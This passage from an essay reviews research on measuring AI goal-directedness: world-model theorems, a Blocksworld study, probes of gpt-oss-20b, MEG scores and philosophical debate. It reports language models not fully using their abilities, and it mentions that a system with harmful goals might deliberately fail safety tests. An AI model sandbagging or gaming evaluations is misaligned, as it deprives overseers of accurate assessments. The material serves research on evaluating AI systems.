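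Goals with a single target state reveal much less. A robot that keeps trying to move right will eventually reach cell 5 with probability 1, whether its wheels slip one time in ten or nine times in ten, so its success gives no information about the slip rate. The error formula gives no useful limit at depth 1, and Richens and colleagues also prove that even a perfect policy for goals about the next state reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. Pursuing richer goals is therefore a more substantive requirement on an agent than reaching target states, which may take little more than persistence.

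*General Agents Contain World Models* tested the method in random environments with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals at every depth tested, so the theorem gave no guarantee. The average error in the recovered probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of goals the agents had learned to handle. A later extension, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, covers agents that act at random or see only part of the state. It also needs only goals with two alternatives (width 2).

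A variant of the theorem covers agents with false beliefs. If an agent's choices are close to optimal according to its own model of the world, the same procedure recovers that model. An observer could learn, for example, that the robot with the faulty map believes the machine is in cell 1. But the variant assumes that the agent has a model and acts consistently with it, whereas the original theorem assumes only that the agent succeeds.

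Neither version shows that the agent has goals of its own, because the observer supplies the goals. The two versions also don't show that the agent uses a model to plan, because the theorem applies to any policy that meets the requirement, including an enormous table of responses to every history and goal. The goals don't include "always" or "as many as possible", so the theorem doesn't cover skill at keeping within bounds or maximizing output.

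An agent that succeeds at many goals in one environment may still fail to adapt to a new one. Suppose two features of the state always change together. An agent that knows their joint probabilities can plan for any goal in that environment, but those probabilities usually don't show which feature causes the other. The agent needs to know this if somebody intervenes on one of the features. Richens and colleagues conclude, using an earlier result, that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. A system could therefore meet their requirement and still fail the causal test of Kenton and colleagues.

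### Effort and ability in language models

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* scores a model by comparing its performance with its ability. The paper estimates that ability by testing each part of a task separately.

The tasks took place in a simulated Blocksworld with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent. There were four tasks:

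- build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after measuring them;
- divide blocks of known height between two towers so that the lower tower is as high as possible;
- work out that division and also build it, while 20 per cent of actions go wrong at random and irrelevant text from Wikipedia sometimes appears;
- do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

A model can meet these goals to a greater or lesser degree, since no fixed height counts as success. For the first task, the researchers asked each model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. In 10,000 simulations, they added errors of this size to the true heights and picked the two blocks that then seemed tallest. They used the average height of the resulting towers as their estimate of what the model could do with full effort.

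They tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

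The scores compared each model's performance with what its separate abilities predicted. Although no model did the third task perfectly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very highly on it because they did about as well as predicted. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but on the full task it did no better than models that were worse at building, so its score was lower.

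The ranking of models was similar across the four tasks, and broadly similar in a separate test of whether they would rebuild a tower after it fell. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement did not bring it close to full use of its abilities. The researchers also had the Gemini models do the parts of the task one after another in a single conversation. The models generally performed better this way than on the undivided task, so long conversations do not fully explain the shortfall.

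This is fairly good evidence that a model can be able to do a task without trying fully to do it. It relies on the assumption that a small task demands less motivation than a large one. A model might also fail the large task because it doesn't see how the parts fit together, though the researchers found few such cases in the transcripts. They assessed only how fully models pursued the goal in the prompt. A model that stops taking measurements early may be pursuing another goal that training gave it, such as finishing promptly. The models are now old, so the method is more useful than the ranking.

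### Looking inside a language model

Arghal and colleagues both tested an agent's behaviour and examined its internal activity. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to reach a goal square in grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, with varying numbers of walls. For each combination of grid size and wall density, they generated ten grids and ran the agent ten times on each.

They first changed the grids without changing their difficulty. Reflecting, rotating, or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference to performance. This counts against a fixed preference for some direction, which is the rule-following robot's error.

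Another experiment resembled devaluation. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. With the door removed, the agent still picked up the now useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. Its success rate was 71.4 per cent, compared with 75.5 per cent in the same grids without a key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. Unlike a rat in a devaluation experiment, the model had no earlier training in these grids, so the habit would have to come from its general training.

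To find out what information about the grid the model's activations encoded, the researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to predict the contents of each square from those activations. The probes identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly and did best on 11-by-11 grids, at 75.7 per cent. Simpler linear probes reached only 39 per cent on grids of that size. The maps recovered by the neural networks were imprecise, but on average they placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions.

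Arghal and colleagues then checked the agent's moves against these maps. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid were optimal on the recovered map. Such mistakes may come from a false belief, as with the robot that has the wrong map, rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But overall, the agent's moves fit the recovered maps less well than the real grids. In the smallest grids, 97.3 per cent of moves were optimal on the real grid and 90.1 per cent on the recovered one. Allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal raised the recovered map's figure above the real grid's, but this is weaker evidence, because with enough possible positions, almost any move is optimal for some combination of them.

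A probe could also partly recover the model's plans from its activations. It predicted the next move correctly 66 per cent of the time from activations recorded just after the model had reasoned, compared with 42 per cent before reasoning. Longer plans were easier to recover before reasoning, when the probe got the next five moves all correct in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. The accuracy of the maps fell from 75 per cent before reasoning to 60 per cent after. The model seems to shift from representing the whole grid to choosing its next move.

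A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model used this information, Arghal and colleagues replaced some activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal was in a different place. This changed the agent's moves only when they replaced activations in all layers at once and at certain positions in the text. Changing the activations that the probes had read, one layer at a time, had no effect. The study therefore shows that the model contains information about its position, its goal and its next moves, but it does not yet show that the representations the probes found guide the model's behaviour.

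### Behavioural and mechanistic definitions

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* contrasts behavioural and mechanistic definitions. Under a behavioural definition, a system is goal-directed if assuming it has a goal helps predict what it does. Under a mechanistic definition, that assumption must help predict the system's internal structure. Roughly, the system must divide into a compact representation of a goal and a process that optimizes for it. The mechanistic definition leaves out far-sightedness because this may depend only on the discount factor.

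Suppose a robot looks up its moves in a table that lists the right move for each of the 25 combinations of its own cell and the machine's. It behaves just like a planner wherever we put the machine on the line. A behavioural definition treats the two alike, while a mechanistic one counts only the planner as goal-directed. If we add a sixth cell and put the machine there, the planner can still reach the machine, but the table has no entry for that case.

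In a comment on the post, Shimi similarly argued that two mechanisms that behave alike in every possible situation don't differ in any way that matters. In his view, the real problem is that we observe only some situations. This is the best argument for a behavioural definition. Such a definition also applies to systems whose internals are secret or poorly understood, and it doesn't require a theory of what a goal looks like inside a neural network. The post leaves open whether a collection of rules of thumb could reliably achieve complicated goals in varied environments. The theorem of Richens and colleagues partly answers this, since such a collection would have to encode accurate predictions, though not necessarily a separate goal or a search.

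The best argument for a mechanistic definition is that some situations cannot be tested. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with harmful goals might behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, when doing so served those goals. More tests of the same kind would not help if the system could recognize them. MacDermott and colleagues add that knowing the algorithm inside a network might show which variables it is directed at, including ones the observer had not thought to measure. In 2024, however, they considered behavioural methods more tractable. The weak results from replacing activations in gpt-oss-20b suggest that locating a goal inside a model is still difficult.

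Behaviour under a stated range of changes is a better basis for a definition than internal evidence, because it makes clear which observations would refute the claim that a system has a goal. Internal evidence is most useful for judging how the system would respond to changes in that range that can't be staged safely or convincingly.

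## State what the attribution depends on

Anyone who claims that a system pursues a goal has to specify five things to give the claim a definite meaning: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables describe them and in how much detail, which goals are candidates, what the system would do without a goal (the baseline), and which environments the claim covers. Changing any one of these can change the conclusion, even if the system's behaviour stays the same.

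The table shows this with MEG scores, in nats, for six moves from cell 3. The first and last rows give scores for the goal of making clips, and the other rows give scores for whichever goal best predicts the robot's behaviour.

| What to declare | What the robot does | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | A planner sends random commands, and a controller replaces each of them with "right" | Planner alone: 0 | Planner and controller: 3.82 |
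| Variables | Stays in cell 3 | Which cell the robot is in: 6.59 | Only whether it is in cell 5: 0.41 |
| Class of goals | Makes a clip every second step | Preferences among cells: 2.15 | Preferences that also depend on the previous step's output: 6.59 |
| Baseline | Stays in cell 3 | Equal chances of left, right and staying: 6.59 | Equal chances of left, right and ten ways of staying: 1.09 |
| Environments | Always moves right | Machine always in cell 5: 3.82 | Machine equally often in cells 1 and 5: 0.55 |

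The baseline example assumes that the robot has ten brake settings, which an observer could count as ten separate ways of staying put. MEG's baseline gives every option the same probability, so with that count a random robot would have a 10 in 12 chance of staying put at each step. It would stay put for all six steps about a third of the time, so staying put throughout is weak evidence of a goal.

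The best place for the boundary may also change over time. In *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, Gupta (2024) suggests that the line between actions and observations can move as an agent gains control and understanding of its environment.

Goal-directedness is hard to define without listing environments. A definition might call a system goal-directed if it would still reach its goal in different circumstances, but Tugby (2024) argues in *The property of goal-directedness* that such definitions tend to be circular, trivial or open to counterexamples, as do definitions of dispositions. A fragile glass would break if somebody dropped it, but not if they had packed it in foam first. Similarly, the clip-seeking robot would go to cell 1 if somebody moved the machine there, but not if they cut a wire while moving it. Excluding every change that stops the robot from pursuing clips would make the definition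 circular. An explicit list of changes avoids this, but the claim then covers only the changes on the list.

### Variables that nobody recorded

Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for goals about its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs. Measuring how goal-directed it is towards something the text affects, such as whether a reader buys a product, would be more informative.

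The opposite mistake is to leave out the variable that matters. Suppose a collector walks past 20 stones that look identical and picks up ten, apparently at random. If the goal can depend only on how the stones look, it must value them all equally. The best model then predicts that the collector takes each stone with a probability of one half, and the collector's score is 0. An observer then notices a magnet in the collector's glove and finds that the ten stones in the bag are the magnetic ones. Once magnetism is among the variables, the goal of collecting magnetic stones predicts every choice, and the score rises to 20 log 2 = 13.9 nats.

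Adding hidden properties can also lead an observer to attribute goals that aren't there. "Being one of the ten stones in the bag" fits just as well as magnetism, but the observer has derived it from the behaviour. Even a property that the observer can measure independently may fit by luck. If each stone is equally likely to have or lack some irrelevant property, that property will match all 20 choices about one time in a million. An observer who tries a million such properties, all unrelated to each other, has a 61 per cent chance of finding at least one that matches. The observer should therefore settle on magnetism first, then test whether it predicts what the collector does with the next 20 stones.

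MacDermott and colleagues conclude that MEG measures how much evidence a set of variables provides about a system's goal-directedness. A low score may only mean that the observer measured the wrong variables.

### The case against objective measurement

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen, argues that better variables won't solve the problem. One of its arguments is that we can always add another condition to a goal, and the behaviour so far may not show whether the condition belongs there. Someone who wants to win a tennis match may play exactly like someone who wants to win it within a certain time. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece or any cheese, and may want to eat it now or only to secure it for later.

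Experiments can settle any particular question of this kind. Abel and Ho describe a rat whose goal is either to get yellow and blue pieces of cheese or to get yellow and pink ones, and the two goals lead to different behaviour. Arghal and colleagues also cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that behavioural experiments can, in principle, identify an agent's goal. The result requires an observer who has full information and can design the environments, and an agent that maximizes its utility perfectly and generalizes perfectly to new environments. Assuming perfect maximization rules out the robot that dislikes clips and plans backwards, which Armstrong and Mindermann could not exclude by observation alone. But real agents make mistakes, and a goal can be refined endlessly. Rajcic and Søgaard therefore have good reason to deny that a finite set of observations picks out one exact goal, though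 this doesn't show that all goals fit the observations equally well.

Rajcic and Søgaard next argue that MEG leaves out reasoning about other agents, because it models a single agent in an environment with fixed probabilities. Suppose two mice can smell the same cheese and watch each other move. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The answer depends on what each mouse expects the other to think. Game theory can include this reasoning, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

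This is a good reason to distrust simple models of groups, but a quantity can be objective even when it is too hard to calculate. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent. A commenter on *grokking the intentional stance*, a post about Dennett's theory, likewise argues that if nobody could know for sure that the sky was blue, it would not follow that the sky had no colour.

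Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system does not establish its goal either, because different mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. Part of the goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be searching for cheese without having any representation of cheese. To test whether goals can be identified from a network's raw weights, they trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks. Classifiers trained to tell from the weights which task a network had learned did no better than chance.

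The experiment shows that reading a task from weights can be hard, but it is weak evidence that the weights contain no task. One could presumably identify the task by giving each network examples from both tasks and seeing which it classified correctly. Other researchers have had some success with activations, for example by using probes to recover maps and plans from gpt-oss-20b.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a system fits the formal model an observer has chosen. They want researchers to state their assumptions prominently and use such scores only where those assumptions are reasonable.

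Their alternative is to simulate many agents acting together and watch what develops, without first trying to detect a goal. Researchers could see whether a pattern of behaviour persists, whether it responds to norms, and how it changes under different constraints. They could also test a dangerous system this way before anyone released it. The proposal draws on biology, including a study of mice whose brain cells tracked progress through a task rather than a particular goal.

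Simulations would be especially useful for the two mice, whose behaviour is hard to analyse one animal at a time. But to decide whether behaviour persists in a simulation, an observer still has to declare which behaviour, and after which interruptions. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that a simulation that is realistic today may become irrelevant if people start using AI agents differently.

### Four commitments behind a claim of agency

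*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* extends the argument from goals to agency as a whole. It adopts four conditions for agency, largely from a definition by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues. An agent must be distinct from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have goals or norms, and adapt its behaviour to pursue them. Deciding whether a system meets each condition requires a prior commitment, and the paper calls the set of four commitments a reference frame.

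The first condition requires a commitment to a boundary between the agent and its environment. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on the activity. In a learning program that contains a neural network, the boundary could enclose the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. Even the optimal policy can depend on this choice.

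The second condition distinguishes a bird that flaps its wings from a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it. The causal test of Kenton and colleagues can make roughly this distinction, but they acknowledge that its result depends on the choice of variables.

The third condition requires a further principle, such as Dennett's appeal to usefulness, to separate meaningful goals from silly ones. Without one, a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing that, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

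Disagreement over whether a system is adaptive can come from disagreement over which changes count as adaptation. Suppose a robot with a fixed policy goes left when it sees the machine on the left and right when it sees the machine on the right. The robot is adaptive if any change of output in response to an input counts, but not if the policy itself has to change. Both descriptions of the robot are accurate.

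These examples make a convincing case that claims about agency need declarations. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* is less convincing when it calls the choice of declarations arbitrary. An observer who has to declare a boundary can still have good reasons to prefer a particular one, such as wanting to know which component to repair. The comparison with reference frames in physics is also incomplete. If a passenger walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour in a train travelling at 100, adding the two speeds gives the passenger's speed relative to the ground. No similar rule converts a MEG score for one set of variables into a score for another, so the observer has to calculate the new score from the behaviour. The paper presents its argument as purely philosophical and leaves a formal definition of frames, and principles for choosing between them, to later work.

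Some theorists of biology deny that an observer has to supply the goal. *A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that a living system's most basic goal comes from its own organization, which tends to restore the conditions it needs to continue. A machine's goal usually comes from outside. This account gives a principled reason to favour one goal over the others, since some disturbances destroy an organism. But an observer must still decide what counts as the same organization continuing, and knowing that an organism tends to survive does little to identify its more specific goals, such as running a marathon.

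### Patterns that exist whether or not anyone sees them

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argues that we are free to choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that whether it predicts successfully is an objective fact. He rejected the view that goals depend on the observer, although his theory is often the starting point for it.

Dennett considers a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. The intentional stance correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we already knew that and chose the belief and desire to fit. MEG scores the lectern 0 if the observer models it as having no alternative to staying put. If the observer models it as also able to move left or right, it scores 6.59 nats over six steps, like the robot that stays in cell 3. Dennett requires the stance to add to what we can predict, which is a reason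 to prefer the first model.

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised the harder case of Martians with superhuman intelligence, who might predict everything people do from physics alone, without mentioning beliefs or desires. Dennett replies that they would still miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares with countless different finger movements and tones of voice, all with practically the same effect on the market, and someone who sees only the movements doesn't see what they have in common.

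Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list, even if nobody has found that description. For example, listing every dot in a 900-dot grid of alternating black and white blocks takes 900 bits. If a few dots are the wrong colour, it is shorter to describe the blocks and list the exceptions. This is still shorter when a quarter of the dots are wrong at random, since the exceptions take about 730 bits, but not when half are wrong. By this test, the pattern in the collector's choices was real before anyone noticed the magnet, provided that there are enough stones to make a description that includes magnetism shorter than a list of every choice.

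This is a strong reply to the claim that goals are only interpretation. People can disagree about which patterns to look for, but changing their point of view can't make a bad prediction come true. Dennett observes that nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns astrologers see in events.

More than one pattern may pass the test, however. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Their predictions usually agree, and when they don't, sometimes one is right and sometimes the other. Both do much better than chance, but neither can find a way to improve, and each treats their failures as noise. Dennett accepts that there may be no further fact about which interpretation is correct, and that the choice between such patterns can depend on practical interests. One observer may want quick predictions and tolerate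 more errors, while another may put in more work to avoid them.

McAllister raised a related problem for James Bogen and James Woodward's account of scientific data. Data contain many patterns, so scientists need a way to tell which ones are evidence of a phenomenon in the world. They cannot always do this by checking whether a pattern shortens the description of the data, because several patterns may do so.

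Dennett expects the problem to shrink as systems become more complex. A simple thermostat's mechanism could equally well control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about it is specific to heat. A thermostat that could also see people shivering, work out that it is in Winnipeg in December, buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the draught-proofing would suit hardly any other job. It would be much harder to interpret as pursuing anything but a warm room. The five-cell robot is therefore an unusually bad case for objectivity, because its few states and moves allow many interpretations. How much the problem shrinks for a given machine depends on how richly its workings are connected to its surroundings.

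### Comparisons under the same declarations

*The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts that scores such as MEG depend on the set of candidate objectives, and argues that this dependence answers the worry about interpretation by making the interpretation explicit. It adds that a good score shows only that some objective fits the behaviour, not that the objective belongs to the agent.

A complete claim about the robot that seeks the clip machine might go as follows. The system is the robot and its controller. The observer records the robot's cell, the machine's cell and the number of clips. The candidate goal is to make as many clips as possible. The baseline gives each of the three moves an equal chance, and the machine is in cell 1 or cell 5 equally often. With these choices, the robot scores 3.82 nats over six moves from cell 3, compared with 0.55 for the robot that always moves right. Another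 observer can repeat the measurement and check whether the first one made a mistake.

Using the same declarations for every system makes a comparison consistent, but the ranking may still depend on them. For example, suppose one robot stays in cell 3 and another always moves right. The machine is always in cell 5, and the observer looks for the preference among cells that best fits each robot's behaviour. With three options at each step, the first robot scores 6.59 and the second 3.82. If the observer counts ten ways of staying put, the first robot's score falls to 1.09 and the second's rises to 5.32. The first robot therefore counts as more goal-directed only under the first baseline.

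Some rankings are more robust. When the machine is equally often at either end, the clip-seeker scores higher for making clips than the robot that always moves right, even if we count ten ways of staying put. This is because the clip-seeker makes more clips on average, and MEG for a known goal rises with performance above the random level. Researchers who compare systems should therefore repeat the comparison under other reasonable declarations and report where the ranking changes. The Blocksworld study of language models did this for one declaration by varying the task.
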